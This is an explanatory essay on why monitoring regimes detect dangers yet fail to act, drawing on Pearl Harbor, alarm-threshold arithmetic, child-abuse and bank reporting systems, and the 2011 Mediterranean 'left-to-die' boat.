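# Detection without response: why monitoring often fails to lead to action

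## Detection, response and the steps between them

Detection without response occurs when an authority or company finds a danger through its own monitoring but does not act on it in time. At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott picked up a large flight of aircraft on their radar at Opana, near the north shore of O'ahu, Hawaii. A few minutes later they called the army's information centre at Fort Shafter. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the officer on duty there, took the aircraft for American bombers due from the mainland and told the privates not to worry. According to the timeline in the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, the Japanese attack on O'ahu began at 7:50, 48 minutes after the first radar contact.

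A monitoring regime is the set of sensors, people, rules and institutions that watch for a kind of event and are supposed to deal with it. Here it consisted of the radar stations, their crews, the information centre and the fighter aircraft that the centre could send up. A detection occurs when someone in the regime has information that shows or suggests the event. That person does not have to be certain; the privates had a blip and no means of identifying it. A response is an action meant to change the outcome, such as a rescue, a boarding, a warning, a report to the police or the shutdown of a system. Even a careful record of the event is not a response. A response gap exists where a detection called for action under the regime's own purpose or rules and did not get it in time. Without the reference to the regime's own purpose or rules, every disaster that anybody had foreseen would count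 as a response gap.

The problem occurs in very different settings. In 2011, a migrant boat drifted in the Mediterranean after several authorities had learnt of it. Before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, the company behind a chatbot had found a user's violent conversations with it.

Rescue at sea has an unusually clear division of labour, at least on paper. Coastal states have divided the seas into search and rescue regions, and each state is responsible for coordinating rescue in its own. Its rescue coordination centre, a national office, receives distress alerts by radio, telephone or satellite beacon, works out what is happening and sends lifeboats, helicopters or patrol ships, which often belong to other services. The centre can also broadcast a Mayday relay, a radio call that passes on another vessel's distress call and asks nearby ships to help. International law obliges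 the master of any ship who learns of people in distress to go to them unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship. Responsibility for a region gives a state no sovereignty over the water and does not stop anyone else from carrying out a rescue there.

### Six steps

A warning has to get through six steps before it changes anything:

1. Someone detects the event.
2. Someone recognises it as serious, and does not put it down to noise, routine traffic or a hoax.
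3. The warning reaches a person who is responsible for dealing with it.
4. That person, or a body above them, decides to act.
5. The law permits the action.
6. People carry it out while it can still alter the outcome.

The steps do not always come in the same order. At Opana the handover came before the failure of recognition. The privates reported the largest blip they had ever seen, and they reported it to the right place, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*. Tyler then reasonably but wrongly inferred that the blip was bombers flying in from the mainland. A friend had told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music without interruption to guide such flights, and he had heard such music on his drive to work. The reported course was also almost on the line from San Francisco.

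The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) describes how legal and cultural barriers kept American foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so fragments did not reach the people who could have used them. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites research on three cases in which intelligence agencies did produce clear warnings: the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise those warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which the warnings contradicted.

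Each of the six steps takes time. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) describes a point after which a warning brings diminishing returns, because mobilising a defence takes time and each office that handles the warning adds delay. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Hawaii on the morning of 7 December, when effective military action may no longer have been possible.

### The product of the steps

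Let p₁ be the chance that someone detects the event, p₂ the chance that someone recognises it as serious once it is detected, and so on, each chance holding on condition that the warning has passed the steps before. The chance of a response is then the product:

P(response) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection works 95% of the time, four later steps each work 90% of the time, and one more works only 30% of the time. Then about 19% of events get a response (0.95 × 0.9⁴ × 0.3), although the sensors miss only 5%. Perfect detection would raise the response rate to about 20%, while doubling the weak step's success rate to 60% would raise it to about 37%.

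The overall response rate is the product of the success rates of the steps, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. A regime with a step at 0.3 responds to at most 30 per cent of events, even if every other step is perfect. Improving any step by a given proportion raises the overall rate by the same proportion, but a step already at 0.95 can improve by only about 5 per cent. A regime can also do badly without any weak step. Six steps at 0.9 each give an overall rate of about 0.53, so nearly half of all events go unanswered even though every department can report that it succeeds nine times in ten.

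The formula is sound for a single warning, but it misleads planners who assume that one factor can change without affecting the others. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, called analysis and decision "interactive rather than sequential", and gave an example in a footnote. The Israeli command thought an attack more probable in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility when May passed without a war. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues. The alarm in the spring had lowered the chance that anyone would recognise the next one as serious. Ikani describes similar trade-offs. Analysts who hurry a warning upwards have less time to get it right, and those who simplify it to win over a minister may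 lose accuracy. More sensitive sensors can therefore lower the product if the extra alarms wear out the people who have to deal with them.

### The study of warning and response

Scholars came to this problem by studying surprise attacks. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* in 1962. She separated signals, the pieces of evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere. According to Stanford University Press's page for the book, several government agencies held relevant evidence, but some of it was lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, some was slowed by bureaucracy, and the rest was held back by secrecy rules. Nobody at the centre put the evidence together. On this account, collecting more evidence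 may not help, because it brings in noise along with signals.

In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling partly blamed people's inability to act until they are sure the moment has come, by which time it is usually too late. Wohlstetter later compared Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

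Betts went further, arguing that the major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and much less from analysts missing the data. He also doubted the usual reforms. Reorganised agencies, official devil's advocates and worst-case analysis either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. His pessimism concerns strategic warning, where the evidence about another government's intentions is inherently ambiguous. It applies less well to a regime that receives a distress call with a position attached, where organisational changes may achieve much more than he allowed.

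The phrase "warning-response problem" comes from work on preventing wars and atrocities. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) examined how policymakers tend not to take early warnings seriously, let alone act on them. Paul Stares, in *Foreign Policy Crises*, a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that people who study the subject usually separate failures of intelligence from failures of policy response. Ikani considers these two categories too few. Her typology grades a warning from full success to complete failure on three dimensions: the quality of the analysis, the warning's path through the organisation and the receptivity of decision-makers.

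Her scale stops short of action, however. A warning counts as a full success if leaders receive it in time, accept it and consider what to do, so the American warnings of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 qualify even though the invasion went ahead. That standard is fair to intelligence analysts, whose work ends there, but it would make no sense for a rescue service. The six steps therefore also include legal permission and execution.

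This literature is also limited because it consists largely of studies of single failures, many of them American. Successes attract less notice and often stay classified. Some even look like mistakes, since a prediction of an attack turns out false if the attacker calls it off because the victim is ready. Studies of single failures show where warnings can get lost but not how often, so they provide no measured rates to replace the invented ones above.

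### Four explanations for a missing response

Scholars and officials offer four explanations for why a detection led to no action: too little capacity, a missing legal power or duty, unwillingness, and justified restraint. All four can apply to the same case, but the distinction matters because a remedy for one may not address another. For example, extra lifeboats don't help if a minister is unwilling to launch them.

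Capacity includes attention as well as equipment. Betts says that even as a junior member of the US National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, draw on six crises from Rwanda in 1994 to the rise of Islamic State in 2014, and on more than 170 interviews. They accept that states always face more potential crises than they can prevent or prepare for, but do not treat this as an excuse in every case, least of all when a warning was persuasive, timely and plainly important to citizens.

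The legal explanation is that some people who want to act lack the power to do so, as when an officer is not allowed to board a ship or an agency is not allowed to pass on a file. It also covers people who would rather not act and have no legal duty to.

Unwillingness is the hardest explanation to prove because officials seldom write it down. It is usually inferred from the fact that they had the means and legal authority to act but did not. Evidence that they were committed to a competing priority can strengthen the inference. For example, before September 2001 the US administration had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy, and Ikani cites research that found its leaders unreceptive to warnings about terrorists.

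Restraint can also be justified, because acting can do harm and warnings are often wrong. Israel's leaders hesitated to mobilise in 1973 partly because mobilisation might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, and partly because it would have hurt the economy. Both concerns were real, even though war came. Ikani and colleagues hold that policymakers have the right not to prioritise a given threat, and Ikani considers a warning properly handled if leaders dismiss it "on substance". Paris and Berlin doubted the American warnings about Ukraine partly because American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq two decades earlier. Discounting a source with a bad record is sensible, but dismissing a warning on substance also requires examining the source's current evidence.

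Being right most of the time also doesn't justify restraint in issuing warnings. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice, though those two errors were the world wars.

### Telling a response gap from a sound decision

Restraint and neglect look the same from outside, so an inquiry needs to ask four questions to tell them apart. What did the people in the regime know at the time? What did the rules require of them, given what they knew? What could they have done with the means and time they had? Did they record their reasons for not acting?

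The question about knowledge is meant to prevent judgements based on hindsight. People tend to judge a warning process by its outcome, and the political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Ikani quotes, objected that they forget how often someone is "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones". The question about means should make the same allowances as Ikani and colleagues' criteria, which consider how hard the threat was to diagnose, what expertise and instruments the organisation already had, and whether other crises were competing for attention. If the rules called for action but nobody had the means, the failure to act still counts as a gap, but responsibility for it moves to whoever equipped the regime.

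A note of the reasons, written before the outcome is known, is the best evidence that anyone made a decision at all. Without one, a considered decision not to act looks the same as an unread message. The note proves only that someone weighed the matter. Its reasons may be poor, and in an emergency there may be no time to write any. But if the rules left room for judgement, and someone used it on the facts then available and said why, the decision was sound even if a disaster followed.

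Tyler's case shows how the answers can point in different directions. He knew of a very large formation on a plausible course for friendly bombers. The procedure was to plot suspected enemy contacts and send fighters to meet them, but he did not suspect an enemy. About forty minutes remained before the attack, but the plotters had left a few minutes before the call, and the centre had no staff to identify aircraft. Tyler, a fighter pilot, was on his second shift and had received only a brief orientation. The National WWII Museum reports that every board of inquiry he faced cleared him of negligence. That finding is compatible with a response gap, because the radar provided the warning the army had set it up to give, but nobody had taught the officer who received it how to respond.

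## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Kermit Tyler had to judge a single radar blip, but most monitoring regimes produce thousands or millions of alarms. Someone therefore has to set a threshold beforehand for how strong the evidence must be before staff pass a case on or act on it. If the threshold is too high, staff miss real events, and if it is too low, they can't pick out the real events among the false alarms. The right threshold depends on how common the event is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

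### Bayes' rule

Four quantities describe how well an alarm works. Sensitivity is the share of real events that set it off. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. The base rate is how common the event is among everything the regime monitors. The fourth quantity, the share of alarms that are true, matters most to the person who answers them. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, but an alarm that catches 90% of real events can still be wrong almost every time it goes off.

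Bayes' rule connects the four. With s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate:

share of alarms that are true = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The top of the fraction represents true alarms and the bottom represents all alarms. When b is very small, almost everyone monitored is harmless, so even a tiny f produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Moving the threshold changes s and f together. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) models this for banks that look for money laundering. Each transaction has a score for the net evidence against it, and the bank reports every transaction that scores above a cut-off. The scores of guilty and innocent customers form two overlapping bell curves, so a higher cut-off spares more innocent customers but misses more guilty ones. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs better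 evidence, which makes the curves overlap less.

### When an alarm justifies action

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true, but not whether to act on it. For that, a simple rule is to act when

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm given the alarm, e is the chance that acting prevents it, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the loss caused by acting, including harm to people wrongly reported. Rearranged, the rule is to act when p exceeds C / (e × L). L and C have to be in the same unit, which is uncomfortable because it means weighing a death against, say, a police visit to an innocent person. Anyone who sets a threshold makes that comparison, usually without writing it down.

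Delay lowers e, so the case for acting may be strong on Monday but weak by Friday. C is easy to underestimate because much of it falls on people outside the regime. When OpenAI promised to tighten its reporting of users in 2026, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown warned that more innocent people would be flagged. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) quotes his examples of parents reported over a photograph of their child in the bath and travellers who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists.

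The rule treats each alarm separately. If staff cannot handle every alarm, they must also count the harm from those they leave waiting when deciding whether to handle one. They should then start with the alarms where an hour's work prevents the most expected harm.

### A rare event and a common one

In an invented example, a company monitors 1 billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be impressive accuracy for judging intentions from text. It produces 90 true alarms and about 1 million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 11,000 is true. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for about 50 people. If the same number of alarms came every week, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

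Suppose the reviewers keep 80% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 140 is now true. Together, the two stages miss 28 of the 100 planners.

Whether the company should refer all these people to the police depends on how it weighs the benefits of referral against the harms. If each attack would kill five people and a referral prevents it 30% of the time, the 72 true referrals save 108 lives, or one for every 93 people referred. Many people would accept that many brief, polite inquiries to save a life, but far fewer would accept that many armed raids. So a low share of true alarms is not enough to settle the matter. Review also screens out some real attackers. Referring every alarm from the software would save 135 lives, 27 more, but would take about 7,400 referrals per life saved.

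The next example, also with invented numbers, involves a common event. A rescue coordination centre receives 100 calls from overloaded boats, 30 of them from boats in real distress. A crude screen, perhaps a few standard questions, catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 40% of the others.

| | Users planning an attack | Boats in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Cases monitored | 1 billion | 100 |
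| Real events | 100 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| True alarms | 90 | 24 |
| False alarms | about 1 million | 28 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 1 in 11,000 | 46% |

The boat screen has a false-positive rate 400 times as high, yet nearly half the calls it flags come from boats in real distress. The calls it clears are still not safe to ignore, because six of those 48 also come from boats in real distress. If each boat carries 40 people and a launch would save them 80% of the time, sending help to a cleared call saves four lives on average. The centre should therefore respond to every call unless the lifeboat is needed more urgently elsewhere.

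The two regimes need different thresholds for evidence, even if both act once the probability of harm reaches 10%. For the boats, that probability starts at 30%, so the centre should act unless it has fairly good evidence that a boat is safe. For the users, it starts at one in 10 million, so to reach 10% the company needs evidence about 1.1 million times as likely to come from a planner as from a harmless user. In the example, the software supplies a factor of 900 and the reviewers a factor of 80, which multiply to 72,000 and fall short of that. A rescue service that demanded such strong evidence would leave people to drown, while the company would flag 400 million users if it adopted the coastguard's screen.

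A single regime may also need several thresholds, because C rises with the severity of the response. A second look at a conversation takes a few minutes, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Suspending an account requires stronger evidence, and a referral to the police requires stronger evidence still. OpenAI has a separate threshold for police referrals.

### Alarm fatigue

In the example, reviewers keep 80% of the true alarms, which is optimistic given how rarely they would see one. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm gets through 84 in a seven-hour day. If one alarm in 11,000 is true, she comes across a real planner about once every 130 working days. If she dismissed every alarm unread, she would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

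Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention and belief among people who receive mostly false alarms. It is partly tiredness and partly reasonable inference, because someone who has seen thousands of false alarms has good grounds to expect the next one to be false. David Elazar's colleagues in the Israeli command made that inference in October 1973, and disbelief of callers contributed to the Channel sinking of November 2021. If fatigue halves the share of true alarms that the reviewers keep, only 36 planners remain among the referrals, even though the software works as before.

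A manager who lowered the software's threshold because 28 planners were missed would add hundreds of thousands of false alarms and tire the reviewers further.

### The CyberTipline

An organisation is most tempted to lower its threshold for filing reports when another organisation has to read them. In the United States, companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run this clearing house since 1998. NCMEC tries to work out where the offence took place so that it can pass the report to the police there.

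In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) at the Stanford Internet Observatory credited the system with helping to rescue children and arrest abusers, but found that it was widely seen as falling short of its potential. According to HSToday's *Stanford Report Calls for Overhaul of Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, they concluded from interviews and visits to NCMEC that the volume of reports often overwhelmed the police, and that many reports lacked the detail needed to act on them.

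The total has since fallen, from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. NCMEC attributed the fall to changes in reporting, including a new way to bundle reports of viral content, and warned against reading it as a decline in abuse. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for 2025, more than three quarters of them from five companies. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

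The other reports differ from the false alarms in the worked example, because a report can be accurate and still give the police nothing to act on. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted in 2025, only 28% were unique, since the same footage circulates for years. More than 10% of the companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. Amazon AI Services alone sent over 1.1 million reports about material in AI training data, and none contained usable information about an offender or a victim. Bayes' rule doesn't capture this problem, because raising the share of true reports would not supply the missing information.

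In 2024, Congress widened companies' reporting duty through the REPORT Act, which requires them to also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records a more than twelvefold rise in reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the Act and considers the new figure closer to the truth. That is plausible, because companies previously had no duty to report these cases, but the figure counts reports, not confirmed victims.

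A change in the law can also reduce the number of reports. European Union rules barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material from December 2020 until a temporary exemption took effect, and in that period reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April 2026. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the amount of abuse, and a regime judged by it can look better or worse without any child being safer.

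Some remedies improve the incoming reports without changing the threshold. NCMEC labels files by content and the child's apparent age, then matches later copies automatically, so that its staff can concentrate on new images. It separates reports that contain enough for the police to act on from those that are only informational, and it publicly names companies whose reports often lack a location. It says Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved their reports markedly in early 2026. Naming companies takes little effort, and it shifts some of the burden of a poor report back to the company that sent it.

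### Banks and the boy who cried wolf

American banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They file a currency transaction report automatically for cash transactions above $10,000, and a suspicious activity report when they judge that something looks wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives totals of 21.5 million currency transaction reports for the year and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2022.

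*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' own lobby, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The lobby estimates that each report takes 21.41 hours of work, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. For 4.8 million reports, that is either 103 million hours a year or under 10 million. Both have an interest in their estimate, but even the lower one is a large amount of labour.

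*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) uses a formal model to explain why a bank would file so many reports that nobody follows up. In the model, a transfer is money laundering with probability α. The bank examines the transfer and receives a high or low signal, which is correct with probability δ, then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if laundering it did not report comes to light, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

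By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering after a high signal is

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

With invented values of 1% for α and 90% for δ, the probability after a high signal is 8.3%, and after a low signal it is about 0.11%. If the bank reports only high signals, a reported transfer is therefore about eight times as likely to be illegal as an average one. But if investigators uncover one unreported case in ten, the fine is $25 million and filing a report costs $1,000, then staying silent after a low signal costs the bank about $2,800 in expected fines. Reporting the customer is cheaper, even though the bank is 99.9% confident that the customer is innocent. Once the bank reports everyone, the probability for a reported transfer is 1%, the same as for an average one, so investigators learn nothing from a report even if they never tire of reading them.

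Takáts recommends lower fines, perhaps with a small fee for each report so that banks pay something for diluting everyone else's reports. He also finds, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be caught, and a larger fine would push it into over-reporting.

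The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and report numbers rose over about ten years while money laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons. Two studies have tested the model on Italian data. In the first, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy gave banks more discretion over what to report, and concluded that bankers were "likely to 'cry wolf'". They also inferred that fewer guilty transactions went undetected in that period, but they based this on their model's predictions, since nobody can count undetected laundering directly. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined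 to poor reports.

The studies find that pressure raises the number of reports, but differ on whether it lowers their quality. This may be because inspectors can look at how a bank reaches its decisions, while the fines in Takáts's model punish only missed cases. If so, one-sided penalties cause over-reporting more than supervision itself does. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, so American banks still have a strong reason to err on the side of reporting.

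The effect of moving the threshold is easier to measure. Banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling this threshold would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Doubling the separate threshold for cash transactions would have cut currency transaction reports by 65%. Suspicious activity reports would have fallen less because most of them concern sums above even the doubled threshold.

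In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a different approach, in which banks would direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to others. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that a bank cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. That eases some of the fear behind defensive reports, but according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), the proposal does not change the reporting requirements themselves.

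### The value of an unread report

Sources for the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on leaked suspicious activity reports, told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most such reports. Systematic figures exist mainly for currency transaction reports, which cover cash transactions and require no suspicion. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. They had opened only 7.6% of even the 2014 reports, which had been available longest. Yet an estimated 91% of the agencies called these reports important to their investigations or prosecutions.

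The two findings are compatible because investigators use the reports as a searchable archive. They rarely read new reports, but when they have a suspect they search for the name, and a report filed years earlier may reveal an account or an associate. Nobody can know at the time of filing which 5% will matter. FinCEN's figures for criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, fit this pattern. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank's filing, but 88.6% had at least one filing on the main subject.

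The larger figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Businesses that handle a lot of cash routinely generate filings, so an investigator who picked such a business for other reasons would usually find one, and its existence doesn't show that it helped. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that if the reports are useful mainly once the police have noticed a crime, the police could get the same information with a warrant. His headline number is shaky because it rests on an estimated total and covers one agency. His argument about warrants still deserves an answer, and GAO's interviews provide part of one. Officials said that a report may name the person who brought in cash for a business, which ordinary bank records may not, and that other sources often take longer.

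Agencies can also read reports as they come in, if someone pays for the staff. Teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to review bank filings, choose which to pursue and assign each lead to an agency, according to the IRS. They seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years. Keeping an archive also carries risks, because it holds sensitive records on millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had failed to meet several of its data protection obligations, FedScoop reported.

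So a low reading rate does not prove a response gap. If a regime exists to support investigations, an unread report serves its purpose as long as investigators can find it later. This defence applies to tax fraud and money laundering, which prosecutors can pursue years afterwards, but not to a child in immediate danger, a planned attack or a sinking boat. In those cases, e has fallen to zero by the time anyone has a reason to search the archive.

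## Naming who must act: migrant boats in the Mediterranean

An alert about a sinking boat stops being useful within hours, so someone who receives it has to quickly accept responsibility for the boat. In 2011 and 2023, several authorities knew the position of an overloaded migrant boat in the Mediterranean well before most of its passengers died. No authority accepted responsibility in the 2011 case. Hundreds of people also drowned in 2023, even though Greece was clearly responsible and the other authorities knew it. All times below are in GMT.

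### The left-to-die boat

In March 2011 an international coalition, soon under NATO command, was bombing Colonel Gaddafi's forces in Libya and enforcing an arms embargo off the coast. Early on 27 March a rubber boat left Tripoli for the Italian island of Lampedusa with 72 people on board, most of them Ethiopians. The smugglers had told them the crossing would take 18 hours, and had taken away most of their food and water to make room for more people.

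Two investigations reconstructed what followed. Tineke Strik, a Dutch senator, led one for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. Her report, *Lives lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2012), drew on the survivors' testimony and more than 40 telephone recordings from the rescue coordination centre in Rome. Charles Heller and Lorenzo Pezzani, then doctoral students at Goldsmiths, University of London, ran the other under the name Forensic Oceanography. Their *Report on the "Left-To-Die Boat"* focused on where the boat had been and which ships were near it.

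At 14:55 on 27 March a French aircraft photographed the boat and sent its position to Rome. The boat was under way, and the aircraft's crew estimated that about 50 people were on board. Later that afternoon, with little fuel and no land in sight, the passengers used a satellite phone to call Father Mussie Zerai, an Eritrean priest in Rome, who called the rescue centre at 16:28. The centre then called the boat, but the phone's battery died as the officer asked for a location. The satellite company gave the centre the boat's position, about 60 miles off Tripoli.

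Over the next three hours the centre telephoned and faxed its counterpart in Malta, sent a distress message to all ships in the Sicily Channel and faxed NATO's command in Naples. It also informed Frontex, the European Union's border agency. The centre repeated the distress message to ships every four hours for ten days.

A military helicopter reached the boat within a few hours of the priest's call. The passengers held up their babies and their empty fuel tanks. According to Heller and Pezzani, the helicopter left, came back some hours later, lowered eight bottles of water and some biscuits, and left again. Survivors told Strik that the crew had gestured to them to wait. The man steering the boat was sure that rescue was coming and afraid that the rescuers would arrest him as a smuggler, so he threw the satellite phone overboard. The helicopter's visit therefore left the passengers with no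 way to report that rescuers had not come.

The crews of several fishing boats sailed away from the migrants, though one Tunisian crew pointed out the direction of Lampedusa. Strik found no sign that any of these crews had called a coastguard. The fuel ran out on the morning of 28 March, and after a few days people began to die. Around 3 or 4 April the boat drifted close to a large military ship. Survivors remember sailors watching through binoculars and taking photographs before the ship left. On 10 April the boat washed up near Zlitan in Libya with 11 people alive. One died soon after landing and another in a Libyan prison, leaving nine survivors. Neither investigation could identify the helicopter or the warship.

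### What each authority expected of the others

Strik asked the authorities why they had not sent help, and their answers show how each could regard the boat as somebody else's responsibility.

| Authority | What it knew | Why it sent no help |
|---|---|---|
| Rome rescue centre | The position and the calls for help | The boat was in Libya's region, and Rome had emergencies in its own |
| Malta rescue centre | Rome's call and fax | Rome had learnt of the boat first and had not asked Malta to act |
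| Tripoli rescue centre | Probably nothing | It was not responding to Rome |
| Italian naval command | That a NATO frigate was close to the boat | It left NATO to direct its own ships |
| NATO command in Naples | Rome's fax | It did not read the fax as a request for help |
| Spanish frigate *Méndez Núñez* | Nothing, according to Spain | Spain denies that the frigate received the alert or was 11 miles away |

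The Italian authorities were seriously short of capacity. Between 26 and 28 March, they dealt with incidents involving about 4,300 people and rescued around 2,000 of them from distress. The centre in Rome could still have asked someone else to send a ship to this boat, but Strik found that it never explicitly asked anyone. In its fax to NATO, the centre gave the boat's position, described it as "probably in difficulty" and asked for news of any sighting. NATO later objected that the message had not followed the standard format and "did not convey a sense of seriousness or urgency". That criticism is fair, but it is a poor reason for inaction, since an officer in Naples could have telephoned Rome to ask what the centre wanted.

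The same evening, an officer at the Italian naval command told Rome that the *Méndez Núñez* was about 11 miles from the boat. Rome concluded that the frigate must have received the general distress message and took no further action, without checking whether anyone on board had read it. NATO says that it forwarded the fax to its ships, while Spain says that the frigate never got it. NATO also says that its nearest ship was 24 miles away, not 11. The disagreement over distance matters less than Rome's failure to check, because Maltese officers told Strik that they look for ships within 100 miles when they organise a rescue.

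Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each party to do less when it knows that others could act too. To take invented numbers, suppose that an authority which knows it is alone would act 90% of the time. If ten authorities know of the emergency and each relies on the others so heavily that it acts only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Telling nine more authorities has lowered the chance of a rescue. The formula also assumes that the ten decide independently, which overstates the chance that any of them will act. In 2011 several of them were working from the same loosely worded messages, so they shared a reason to hold back.

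Guidelines from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, already made the first rescue centre contacted responsible for a case until another centre accepted it. No other centre had accepted this one, so in Strik's view Rome was still responsible. But the guidelines do not bind states. The binding treaty on search and rescue gave the first centre a clear duty to take charge only when the boat's position was unknown. Rome had found out where this boat was, so its duty under the treaty was less clear.

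The threshold for calling a boat distressed was also a problem. Rome and Malta had information that the boat was still moving under its own power, which made the call seem less urgent. Strik objected that an overloaded dinghy far from land, with almost no food, water or fuel, is in distress whether or not its engine is running. The death rate on the crossing supports her objection. Heller and Pezzani cite figures from the blog *Fortress Europe*, compiled mainly from press reports, which imply that about one in 19 people who left Libya by sea in 2011 died on the way. At that rate, nearly four deaths would be expected on a boat carrying 72 people, even before any distress call, and a working engine is weak evidence against a risk that large.

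### Reconstructing the drift

After its phone went overboard, the boat left no electronic trace, so Heller and Pezzani had to work out its course from three kinds of evidence.

The investigators began with the account of one survivor, Dan Haile Gebre, and relied on it most because it was detailed and agreed best with the other data. They then compared it with interviews with five other survivors. The survivors disagreed about dates but largely agreed on the order of events and the intervals between them, so the investigators could date other events by counting backwards and forwards from those with a known time. For example, survivors said they had rung the priest 15 to 18 hours after leaving Tripoli. Records show that the call was made on the afternoon of 27 March, so the boat must have left in the first hours of that day.

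Three recorded positions then made it possible to map the account: the French aircraft's sighting at 14:55, the satellite company's fix at 16:52, and the phone's last signal at 19:08, probably just before the phone went into the water. After that signal, the boat waited for several hours, then motored north-north-west until its fuel ran out between 06:00 and 08:00 the next morning. Richard Limeburner, an oceanographer at Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States, calculated where the boat would have started drifting if the fuel ran out at 06:00 or at 08:00, about 22 and 31 nautical miles from the last signal respectively. He then used wind and current data to model where the boat would have gone.

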